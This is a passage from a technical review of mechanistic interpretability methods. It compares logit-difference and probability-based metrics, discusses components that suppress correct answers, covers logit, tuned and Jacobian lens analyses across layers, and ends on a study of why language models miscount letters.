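Recent benchmarks mostly use the logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared ways of finding circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

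```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))
```

This ratio has the same form as a restoration score. In the empty circuit, every component's output comes from the other prompt. The metric m is the logit of the other prompt's answer minus the logit of the original answer. This reverses the usual sign, but the reversal cancels in the ratio.

Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, and they note that no choice is perfect because the metric helps to define the task. They once describe a faithfulness of 1 as giving the two answers identical "probability differences". Strictly, it means an identical logit difference, which fixes the ratio of the two probabilities but not their difference.

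They measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes and summarised the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it rewards circuits that perform the task well. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a circuit for being weaker or stronger than the full model.

A circuit can score much higher than the full model when the metric is logit difference. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a performance ratio of 3.20 for one method based on path-averaged gradients, on the name task in Gemma-2 2B. Its circuits therefore had about three times the full model's faithfulness on average, presumably because they left out components that work against the answer. The same method has a circuit-model distance of only 0.04 on this task. These two results must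 come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 would make the distance at least 2.2.

A probability gap would hide most of this excess. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the difference between their logits is 4 in the full model, −4 in the empty circuit and 12 in the circuit under test. Faithfulness is then 2 when measured by logit difference but only 1.02 when measured by probability gap, because the full model's probability gap is already 0.96 and the maximum is 1.

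In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the method that averages gradients along a path did best overall. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, averaging reduced the circuit-model distance from 0.15 to 0.02. These estimates already used the logit difference, so the improvement came from handling curvature inside the model, not in the softmax.

Arad and colleagues kept the same metric when they invited other teams to submit methods. *CircuitKIT* also uses the logit difference by default. Greater-than remains an exception, where Méloux and colleagues use the probability gap instead of the logit difference they use for their other tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports a greater-than probability, the logit difference and KL divergence. The smallest circuits in that paper had a high KL divergence whichever method had found them, so they reproduced the full model's output distribution poorly.

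These benchmarks compare methods with the metric for each task held fixed, so they do not show how much the choice of metric affects the circuit. *S^3martCirc* (2026) provides a more direct test, since it searches for circuits using a weighted mixture of KL divergence and a task loss. Among the five weightings tested on the name task in GPT-2, the best put three quarters of the weight on KL divergence and recovered more of the known circuit than either objective alone. The objective therefore changed which components the search found. But Wang and colleagues originally mapped the known circuit by measuring logit differences, so that circuit is not a neutral standard for deciding which metric is better.

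Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, which provides a more neutral standard. Researchers could search for the circuit with several metrics and count how many of its connections they find with each.

Such a comparison would also have to account for sampling. Méloux and colleagues found that a connection's exact effect varies widely between prompts of the same kind, and that resampling the data can produce a very different circuit even with the same metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), reviewing earlier work on the name task, notes that different combinations of patching method and metric yield different incomplete sets of heads. Some of that disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. To isolate the metric's effect, researchers would need to apply each metric to the same resampled datasets and check whether the circuits differ more between metrics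 than between samples.

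## Components that push against the correct answer

A circuit can have a higher logit difference than the full model if it leaves out components that push against the correct answer. Researchers have found such components in GPT-2 small and several newer models. Some lower the correct answer's logit, some raise a competing answer's logit, and some flatten the whole distribution.

### Three ways for a correct answer to lose

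After components A and B have acted in the toy model, the correct answer, "2", has a logit of 9 and "1" has a logit of 8. The table shows what happens if the next component lowers the logit of "2" by 3, raises the logit of "1" by 3 (as C does), or halves every logit. Calculating the effect of halving requires an assumption about the other tokens in the vocabulary, here that there are 403 of them, each with a logit of 0. S is the combined probability of "2" and "1".

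| | Logit of "2" | Logit of "1" | Δ | P("2") | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 | 8 | +1 | 0.71 | 0.96 | +0.45 |
| Lower "2" by 3 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.11 | 0.89 | −0.68 |
| Raise "1" by 3 | 9 | 11 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.99 | −0.76 |
| Halve every logit | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 | 0.16 | 0.26 | +0.06 |

Lowering the logit of "2" gives the same logit difference as raising the logit of "1" by the same amount, and a similar probability gap, so neither metric distinguishes the two changes. The individual logits do, but only relative to the rest of the vocabulary, because lowering "2" by 3 gives exactly the same probabilities as raising every other token by 3. S also distinguishes them, because it falls when "2" falls relative to the whole vocabulary and rises when "1" rises relative to everything else.

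Halving every logit leaves "2" as the most likely token, so a model that always writes its most likely token would still answer correctly, but one that samples from its probabilities would now write "2" only 16% of the time. The logit difference halves, while the probability gap falls by a factor of about seven because S also falls sharply. A component can cause this flattening through the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do, and direct logit attribution then assigns it almost no effect in either direction.

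### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The negative name mover heads of GPT-2 small lower the correct answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) explains what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and writes a vector that points away from that token's unembedding vector. This lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for "war".

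To see how typical this was, they looked at the 5% of predictions where disabling the head did the most harm. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. Of the cases they sampled from this group, 80% were copy suppression. In one, a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the head kept the model from writing "Adobe" a second time.

The head's weights support the same account. When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit more than almost any other, and for 84.70% of the vocabulary the attended token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. The head should also attend to whichever earlier token the model is about to predict. Given a query that predicted a single token, it matched that token most strongly in 95.72% of cases. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might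 have been matching similar vectors. A comparison with embeddings on both sides gave a much weaker match, which makes that explanation unlikely.

They then removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output and measured the KL divergence between the model's new and original predictions. It was 76.9% smaller than when they removed the head's direct effect altogether. So copy suppression explains most of what the head does, although the researchers could not say exactly when it activates or how strongly. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their accompanying post, reports that a second negative name mover, head 11.10, also performs copy suppression, but to a lesser extent.

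In indirect object identification, the name that the model is about to copy is the right answer, so the same behaviour pushes against it. Head 10.7 therefore receives negative credit on this unusual kind of prompt, even though its behaviour lowers the loss on ordinary text. This fits better with Wang and colleagues' guess that the negative heads protect the model from being confidently wrong than with the suggestion that they result from overfitting.

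Copy suppression also accounts for some self-repair. If a researcher disables a name mover, the model predicts the name less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this effect.

### Readers and brakes

Head 10.7 has a large enough effect to be found on its own, but in newer models, suppression can be spread over many heads that each have very little effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts that teach an arbitrary labelling. Each prompt lists up to twelve sentences with labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with a sentence for the model to label.

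They describe the mechanism as a lookup. Heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels. A signal that some label has occurred more than once switches this lookup on. Without the signal, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and favour neither label. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label.

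Their metric, the margin, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For one-token labels, this is the logit difference. They split the margin among components using the direct logit attribution formula, with the value of r from each run. The contributions added up to the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3 (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The formula is exact, so the error presumably comes from the models' low-precision arithmetic. Qwen's error is about 7% of its average margin, which was 0.68 nats on twelve-sentence prompts.

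Attention heads in Qwen's last six layers wrote nearly all of that margin, 0.66 nats. Heads in layers 21–29, where the readers are concentrated, wrote 0.14, and the late MLP layers wrote −0.11. Judged by these credits, the readers hardly matter. To measure total effects, Gao and Gao replaced the output of a whole group of heads with its average over the prompts. They chose each group on one sample of prompts, tested it on another, and compared it with the same number of random heads from the same layers:

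| | Change in margin | With random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 20 readers disabled | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen, 24 brakes disabled | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama, 20 readers disabled | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama, 24 brakes disabled | +1.90 | +0.12 |

None of the 95% intervals for the readers and brakes included zero, which is strong causal evidence that both groups exist. Disabling the brakes nearly tripled Qwen's margin. The readers' total effect is much larger than their direct credit because most of what they write passes through later attention heads and MLP layers before it affects the logits.

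A search that tests one head at a time could easily miss both groups. Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in Llama, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats; 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. They explain this by the limited strength of each head. No head in Qwen wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. Their test of this idea gave it only weak support. They predicted that disabling the seven largest direct contributors in the late layers would remove 0.3–0.5 nats, but it removed 0.16, with an interval that included zero. When they disabled seventeen readers and amplified the other three, the three could not make up the loss, so the readers probably carry different information as well as adding strength.

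### What the brakes are for

Gao and Gao argue that the brakes correct a bias towards recent labels. The readers attend more strongly to labels near the end of the prompt, so without the brakes the model tends to predict whichever label came last. A component that flattened every prediction equally could not correct this bias, because it would shrink the margin between labels without changing which one was ahead.

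But correcting for recency doesn't obviously explain why disabling the brakes raises the *average* margin so much. If the correct label comes last on about half the prompts, writing against the last label should lower the margin on those prompts and raise it on the others, so the two effects should largely cancel. The large average increase suggests that the brakes also push against whichever label the readers are copying, which is usually the correct one. That would make them more like copy suppression heads, a comparison Gao and Gao also draw when they describe the brakes as pushing back against a label that the model is copying.

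Components that push against the correct answer on some prompts can help it on others. In another experiment, the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", and each prompt appeared once with the natural labels and once with them swapped. Half the sum of the two margins measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words. A head that suppresses the effect of word meaning helps the right answer on swapped prompts, where word meaning favours the wrong one, but works against the right answer on natural prompts.

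Across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average margin on swapped prompts rose from −0.03 to +1.05 nats, and the summed effect of the heads that suppress word meaning rose from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. The readers also grew stronger with size, so four models are too few to determine how much of the improvement came from the suppressing heads.

How the brakes arise in training is still unclear. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, because a recency bias reduces accuracy more on such prompts. After 400 steps, the brakes were about as strong as after the same training on prompts with few examples, and the readers had changed instead.

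The brakes also affect how complete a circuit appears. When Gao and Gao kept only 189 selected heads and the late MLP layers active at the last position in Qwen, its margin on arbitrary labels was 0.89 to 1.26 nats higher than the full model's. With a comparable random set of heads, the margin was 0.64 to 0.98 nats lower than the full model's. The selected heads include some brakes, but many others were left out. Leaving brakes out raises the logit difference, even though the full model with its brakes is less sensitive to the order of the examples.

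### Ruling out impossible digits

Suppression is a sensible way to apply rules that exclude certain answers. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku, where each digit may appear only once in every row, column and 3×3 box. The model has one token for each of the 729 ways to place a digit in a cell, and correctly solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles.

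Many of the Sudoku model's middle-layer heads attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. Direct logit attribution showed that these heads lower the logits of digits already present there and raise the logits of missing digits. Both effects favour the correct digit, which must be one of the missing ones. The logit difference between the correct digit and an excluded one would include both effects, while the correct digit's logit alone would reflect only the increase. If the comparison digit is also still allowed, the head raises both logits, so their difference shows little of either effect.

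Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested whether the model uses this information. They edited the residual stream so that it represented the correct digit as already present in the target cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, where the effect was largest, the correct placement's logit fell by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The model's top prediction also changed in 99% of cases, so the edit did not simply lower all the logits by a similar amount. The experiment shows that the model uses its record of excluded digits, but the evidence for what each head does comes from attribution.

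### Overconfidence in the last layer

Some suppression seems to reduce confidence in general rather than act on a particular token. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is" and found that the final layer worked against the correct answer. In their account, its attention heads add common tokens to the residual stream, and its MLP layer moves the stream towards an "average" token of the training text. They saw this pattern in OPT-1.3B, Llama-2 7B and three sizes of GPT-2, and counteracting it increased the models' confidence in correct facts.

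One metric is the correct token's logit minus the mean logit of the whole vocabulary. Because it compares the correct token with every token, it has no arbitrary baseline and falls when the model moves towards an average prediction. The logit difference between the correct answer and a single rival would fall much less if both answers' logits dropped relative to those of common words such as "the".

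Lv and colleagues think that the final layer protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. This could lower the average loss. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model's top answer is right 90% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.47. A component that reduces this probability to 0.90 lowers the average loss to 0.33, but it raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.11 on prompts where the top answer is right. Researchers usually study prompts that the model answers correctly, so they tend to see only the increase in loss.

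Lv and colleagues call the mechanism universal because they found it in all five models, whatever the task. Gao and Gao's results from newer models partly support this claim. The late MLP layers in Qwen lowered the margin slightly, and disabling the unselected heads in its last eight layers raised it. But Gao and Gao describe these MLP layers as favouring the label that appears most often in the prompt, which differs from moving towards an average token.

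*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to components in the middle and late layers, but it studies the confidence that a model states in words, such as a claim to be 95% sure. This result is compatible with the finding that the last layer lowers the probability of the answer, because a model could do both at once.

### Whether logits miss suppression

If components like these are common, an attribution method must be able to detect them. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) present a fast method that they say cannot. It carries the correct token's unembedding vector backwards through a linearised copy of the model and scores every component with one forward and one backward pass. The scores include effects through later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out. They write that because the method stops at the logits, before the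 softmax, it "structurally misses suppressive mechanisms" such as the negative name mover heads.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and Nanda's finding that probability missed one of those heads while the logit difference detected it. But the new method attributes a single logit, and the two papers are concerned with different blind spots. The table shows how each measure responds to four kinds of component:

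| | Correct token's logit | Logit difference | Correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the correct token's logit | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Raises the rival's logit | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Lowers the rival's logit | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Raises some other token's logit | No change | No change | Falls |

Measuring only the correct token's logit misses every component that affects only other tokens' logits. Jantsch and colleagues note in their results that the method overlooks gains from suppressing competing logits. Probability responds to all four kinds of component, but it barely changes when the correct token is already very unlikely, which is why it missed a head in Zhang and Nanda's experiment.

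The negative name movers lower the logit of the right name itself, so they should receive negative scores even when only that logit is measured. This makes them a poor example of what a single logit misses. Jantsch and colleagues' results suggest that the method can detect such heads. They compared its scores for all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with exact activation patching on 200 prompts from the name task. The two methods gave the same sign for every head with a real causal effect, so any of those heads that worked against the right name received a negative score.

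A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring components could still overlook these heads. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that look only for helpful components will give an unfaithful account of the model. When Jantsch and colleagues restored only the highest-ranked components in the name task, the correct name's probability rose to more than 140% of its value in the full model. It fell again as they restored components that work against the correct name.

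Jantsch and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to adjust the softmax's temperature and carry the attribution through it, and the other is to attribute what the logit scores leave unexplained. They had avoided the softmax because its gradient vanishes when the model is confident and errors there would spread through the whole network.

A logit difference would be simpler for a task with one clear competing answer. The method could start from the correct token's unembedding vector minus the competing token's. Every backward step is linear in the starting vector, so each component's score would equal its score for the correct token minus its score for the competing token. The scores would therefore reflect effects on the competing token's logit without involving the softmax. They would not reflect a component's promotion of a third answer, so a researcher would have to look for that effect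 in the combined probability of the two tokens.

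## Following an answer through the layers

Direct logit attribution measures what each component added to the final logits, but not how the two answers compared at the layer where the component acted. The logit lens estimates this comparison by treating the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final one and turning it into a provisional prediction. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020.

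### Reading a provisional prediction

A researcher applies the lens to one run of the model as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the residual stream at the last position after every layer.
2. Apply the final normalisation to each saved stream, dividing it by its own root mean square.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding to get a provisional logit for every token.
4. Calculate the logit difference, Δ, from the provisional logits.
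5. Apply the softmax, then calculate the two answers' combined probability, S, and the probability gap.

For token t after layer ℓ, the provisional logit is

```
logit(t, ℓ) = u(t) · (γ ⊙ h(ℓ)) / r(ℓ)
```

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero, so the lens shows what the model would predict without those layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that they may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

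After the last layer, the lens should reproduce the model's real output exactly, so comparing the two is a simple check for mistakes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of instructions not to use a particular word, runs this check on every prompt. The first version of the paper applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, an error this check would have caught.

Changes in the lens reading differ from direct credits because the lens uses each layer's scale r instead of the final one. In the earlier two-entry example, the MLP layer lowers the reading even though its direct credit is positive.

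### Why a gap widens

The probability gap between two answers can widen from layer to layer even when the model's preference between them stays the same, so a widening gap doesn't always mean the model is becoming more convinced of one answer. The gap equals S × tanh(Δ / 2), where S is the combined probability of the two answers and Δ is their logit difference. If Δ stays at −1 while S rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the gap goes from −0.02 to −0.44, although the wrong answer remains 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

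Rescaling has a similar effect. If a layer halves r by cancelling part of the stream that the unembedding maps to zero, every logit doubles, apart from any fixed bias. Any existing logit difference also doubles, even though the layer has added no evidence for either answer.

The table compares these cases with real changes in preference. At the start, the correct answer has a logit of 2, the rival has a logit of 3, and each of the 403 other tokens has a logit of 0.

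| | Logit of correct answer | Logit of rival | Δ | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Both answers rise by 6 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0.96 | −0.45 |
| Every logit doubles | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 | −0.41 |
| Rival rises by 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| Correct answer falls by 3 | −1 | 3 | −4 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Three different changes widen the probability gap to between −0.41 and −0.49. Lowering the correct answer's logit by 3 barely changes the probability gap, although it changes the logit difference as much as raising the competing answer's logit by 3.

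The gap can also make a change appear at the wrong layer. Suppose Δ falls from +1 to −1 at layer 15, while S is still 0.05, and S rises to 0.95 at layer 25. The gap falls by only 0.05 at layer 15 and by another 0.42 at layer 25. On a plot of the gap alone, the shift away from the correct answer appears to happen ten layers later than it does.

### Plotting the quantities together

To tell these cases apart, a researcher can plot Δ, S, the gap and the two logits against layer. A single logit has no fixed zero point, so the researcher should first subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary from each of the two. Plotting the standard deviation of all the logits also helps, because pure rescaling multiplies it by the same factor as Δ.

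| Pattern | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| S rises, Δ stays flat and the two logits rise together | The model is settling on this pair of answers without changing its preference between them |
| Δ and the standard deviation of all logits grow by the same factor | Rescaling |
| Δ falls because the rival's logit rises | Promotion of the rival |
| Δ falls because the correct answer's logit falls | Suppression of the correct answer |
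| Δ changes while S is close to zero | A change in preference that the gap will barely register until S rises |

Neither a rise in S nor pure rescaling can fully explain a change in the sign of Δ, because neither can reverse the order of two tokens. Several of these changes often happen at once, so a pattern is a reason to test a particular layer, for example by patching it or disabling its components.

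The plots should also show individual prompts, or at least the spread across them. Suppose Δ is +4 and S is 0.1 on one prompt, while Δ is −2 and S is 0.9 on another. The average logit difference is +1, but the average gap is −0.29. The signs differ because the small S on the first prompt shrinks its gap. Averages can also make an abrupt change look gradual if it happens at different layers on different prompts.

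### How models choose a letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted logits and probabilities side by side for multiple-choice questions with four options. They studied Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B on three tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects. The third task, Colors, tests whether a model can match an answer to its letter. It is almost trivial, because the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists "yellow" among the options.

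To find where the choice of letter enters the stream, they ran the same question with the correct answer in two positions. They copied the stream at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the stream from before layer 24 did not change the predicted letter, but copying it after layer 24 switched the prediction to the other run's letter. They traced this effect to a single attention head by patching heads individually.

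In the lens plots, the predicted letter's logit and probability rose most at layers 26 and 29. The information that determined the answer was therefore present at layer 24 but took a few more layers to become readable as a letter. A researcher using only the lens would have placed the choice at too late a layer.

The two scales gave different results at layer 31. That layer raised the logits of all tokens, which had no effect on their probabilities. On a plot of the winning letter's raw logit, this increase would look like strong late support for the answer.

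Wiegreffe and colleagues also read the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately. At layer 29, both greatly increased the answer letters' logits, but the MLP output raised all four letters by similar amounts. Attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 produced the increase in the logit difference between the predicted letter and its closest rival. This is good evidence that different components of a real model can raise the answers as a group and favour one over the others. Whether the MLP output also raised the letters' combined probability depends on how much it raised the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

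Adding three worked examples to the prompt barely changed Olmo's accuracy but greatly changed its probabilities. With the examples, but not without them, the last three layers raised the logits of all four letters, and the predicted letter ended up with nearly all the probability. A probability gap would make the model look much more confident with the examples, even though it was about equally accurate.

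A logit difference between the listed letters can fail to show whether the model is choosing from those letters at all. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They switched to the listed letters abruptly, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Before the switch, the logit difference between Q and Z might already favour the right answer, but their low combined probability would show that the model was not yet choosing from the listed letters.

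In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a similar division of labour in four other models. They used a version of the lens with a learned correction for each layer and tracked the ranks of the valid options. The options reached the top ranks together, usually in the first half of the network, and later layers then determined which one ranked first.

To check this without the lens, they copied the stream from a sentiment question, whose valid answers were "positive" and "negative", into a run on an MMLU question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. From a later layer onwards, it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens predicted the layer of this change well in three models but not in Llama 3 8B, where invalid answers such as "neutral" stayed among the top ranks. The test shows the layer from which the stream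 determines the set of options, but not that the choice within the set comes later, because the copied stream carries both the set and the choice.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that correct and incorrect answers also rise together on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both answers had low probabilities in the early layers and began to climb at the same layer. The researchers used this to explain why DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting late layers with early ones, gave little or no improvement on most of the models they tested. The answers' combined probability clearly rises. But the plots show only probabilities, so one answer could already have been more likely than the other in earlier layers, where both probabilities were too small for the difference to be visible.

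### When the model says the forbidden word

Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers to 2,500 prompts, with and without an instruction not to use the natural answer. For example, the model had to complete "The capital of France is" without using the word "Paris". The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

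The clearest comparison uses the 903 prompts in the second group. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the instruction contained the forbidden word. The forbidden word's average probability after the last layer was:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Failures | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The final difference between successes and failures is partly built into their definition, but the definition doesn't determine the timing. In the lens plots, the forbidden word's probability was close to zero until layer 21 (the network's layers run from 0 to 27). Under the instruction, in successes it then peaked at about layer 25 and fell, while in failures it kept rising.

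Rana also attributed the forbidden word's logit to attention and MLP layers. At layer 27, the MLP layer added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2. These figures concern a single logit, so they may include an increase shared by the whole vocabulary, like the one at Olmo's last layer. A logit difference would show how much of the 2.7-unit gap between failures and successes affected the model's preference.

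It could also test whether the divergence begins at layer 22. Suppose the forbidden word has a probability of 0.001 in failures and 0.00005 in successes at layer 18. Both would look like zero on Rana's plots, but if a rival word had the same probability in both groups, the logit differences would already be 3 units apart. Part of the explanation would then lie before the last six layers.

Choosing the rival is difficult because a model told to avoid "Paris" has no single alternative. One option is to use the most likely other word at the end of the instructed run, applying the same rule to successes and failures. Using the log-odds of the forbidden word against all other tokens avoids the choice. On that scale, the average probabilities in the table correspond to a drop of about 3.9 in successes and 0.9 in failures. The instruction then had roughly a quarter as much effect in failures as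 in successes, compared with a ninth when measured by probability. This conversion is rough because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. Rana's description of most failures as "suppression that never takes hold" therefore looks somewhat too strong for these prompts.

The patching results support a late effect in successes. On 250 prompts, Rana replaced the stream at the last position with the stream from the run without the instruction. Doing this after layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 in successes, but that follows from the method, because no layers remain and the model reproduces its uninstructed output. The more informative result is that replacing the stream after layer 25 raised the probability by no more than 0.07. The last two layers could evidently still do most of the suppression, presumably because their attention heads can read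 the instruction at earlier positions.

### What the early layers can hide

Early layers may represent an answer in a form that later layers can use but the unembedding cannot decode, so a flat line near zero in those layers does not show that the model has no information about the answer. For this reason, Wiegreffe and colleagues consider negative lens results in early layers uninformative.

Belrose and colleagues found that the problem varies between models. The logit lens gave plausible predictions for GPT-2 but did poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the latest input token. The lens was also systematically biased towards some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of two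 Pythia models of very different sizes differed by 0.0068 bits.

They identified two causes. Later layers may add a similar vector on every prompt, which the lens leaves out when it sets their outputs to zero. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer, while the unembedding matches only the last layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both by transforming the stream before the usual normalisation and unembedding:

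```
corrected stream = A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)
```

In the tuned lens, the matrix A(ℓ) adjusts for the drift and the vector b(ℓ) represents the average output of later layers. Belrose and colleagues trained both to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final predictions. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

The missing average can distort a logit difference as well as a probability. If the later layers of a letter-counting model raise "1" relative to "2" on every prompt, Δ will drift towards "1" across those layers, whichever answer is correct. Averaging Δ over equal numbers of prompts with each correct answer largely cancels this drift, as swapping the names does in indirect object identification.

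Because the tuned lens is trained, its results may partly reflect that training rather than the model. Using this lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top predictions after the first layer, compared with about a third at the end. The logit lens greatly underestimated these tokens' probabilities in early layers. The researchers concluded that models begin with statistical guesses. They argued that the pattern was not an artefact of the lens's training, because the tuned lens gave common tokens about the right average probability. "The" also remained one of the most frequent early predictions after they cut its weight in training by a factor of 1,000.

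But a lens that ignored the stream and always predicted the overall frequency of each token would also get the average probabilities right. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found something close to this in early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant b(ℓ), which is the same for every prompt. If the same is true of Pythia, the early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

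The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the stream by a matrix of derivatives. These measure how a small change at one layer affects the stream near the end of the network, averaged over positions in 1,000 texts. In the last several layers, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same readings. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens revealed intermediate steps that the logit lens missed, while the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead. So the logit lens may place a decision at too late a layer, and the tuned lens at too early a layer. An estimate is more credible if both lenses and a patching experiment agree on the layer.

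In one Jacobian lens experiment on forbidden words, each of 63 prompts implied something without naming it. For example, a prompt might imply France through croissants and the Louvre, and ask Claude to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the stream between about 75% and 92% of the way through the network, Claude became less likely to say "France" under either instruction. When they removed it between 38% and 54%, Claude could still name France, but it wrongly said "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. The early representation of France was therefore helping the model avoid the word, so it would be wrong to count it as support for saying "France".

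## The character-counting study that paired the two metrics

In April 2026, Datta and colleagues used both metrics to explain why language models miscount letters. They argue that the models work out the right count internally and that components in the last layers then override it. They use the logit difference to track how evidence for the right count builds up, and the probability gap to show where and by how much later components override it.

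### The task and the models

Each prompt stops just before the count, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The researchers filled several templates like this one with words from WordNet and Wiktionary and took the most likely next token as the model's answer. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

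On the balanced test set, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the instruction-tuned models scored about 40%. Most of the tuned models alternated between "1" and "2". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still usually answered "1" and did slightly better than the rest. Datta and colleagues attribute this to most letters occurring only once in a word, but always answering "1" on a balanced set scores exactly a third, regardless of how often letters occur only once.

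The Qwen and Gemma base models were less accurate on vowels than on consonants, and also less accurate on letters at the start or end of a word. Both results could arise because these models tended to answer "1". That answer is always wrong for a letter that appears at both ends of a word, and vowels probably repeat more often than consonants. The LLaMA models, which spread their answers evenly, stayed close to chance in every category.

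### Reading the count from the residual stream

To find out whether the models represent the count at all, the researchers trained linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact, here the number of times a given letter occurs, from the residual stream at one layer. No word in the test data appeared in the training data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words. Accuracy depended on where in the prompt the probe read the stream. For Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over letters, it was:

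| Position | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual tokens of the word | Above 90% in the first layers |
| Last token of the word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Below 80% at every layer |

In the other models too, probe accuracy at the word's last token was above 80% at most layers, and the probes could still read the count when the model answered wrongly. However, the model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, where the probes did worst. Datta and colleagues accept that some information is lost before it reaches that token. Part of the failure may therefore come from this earlier loss, not from the last layers overriding the count.

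The average over letters also mixes easy and hard tests. Each probe had to distinguish zero occurrences from every count for which the researchers could find 1,000 words. For a letter like "q", which rarely occurs twice in a word, the only counts may have been zero and one. The probe would then only have to detect whether the letter was present, and random guessing would be right half the time.

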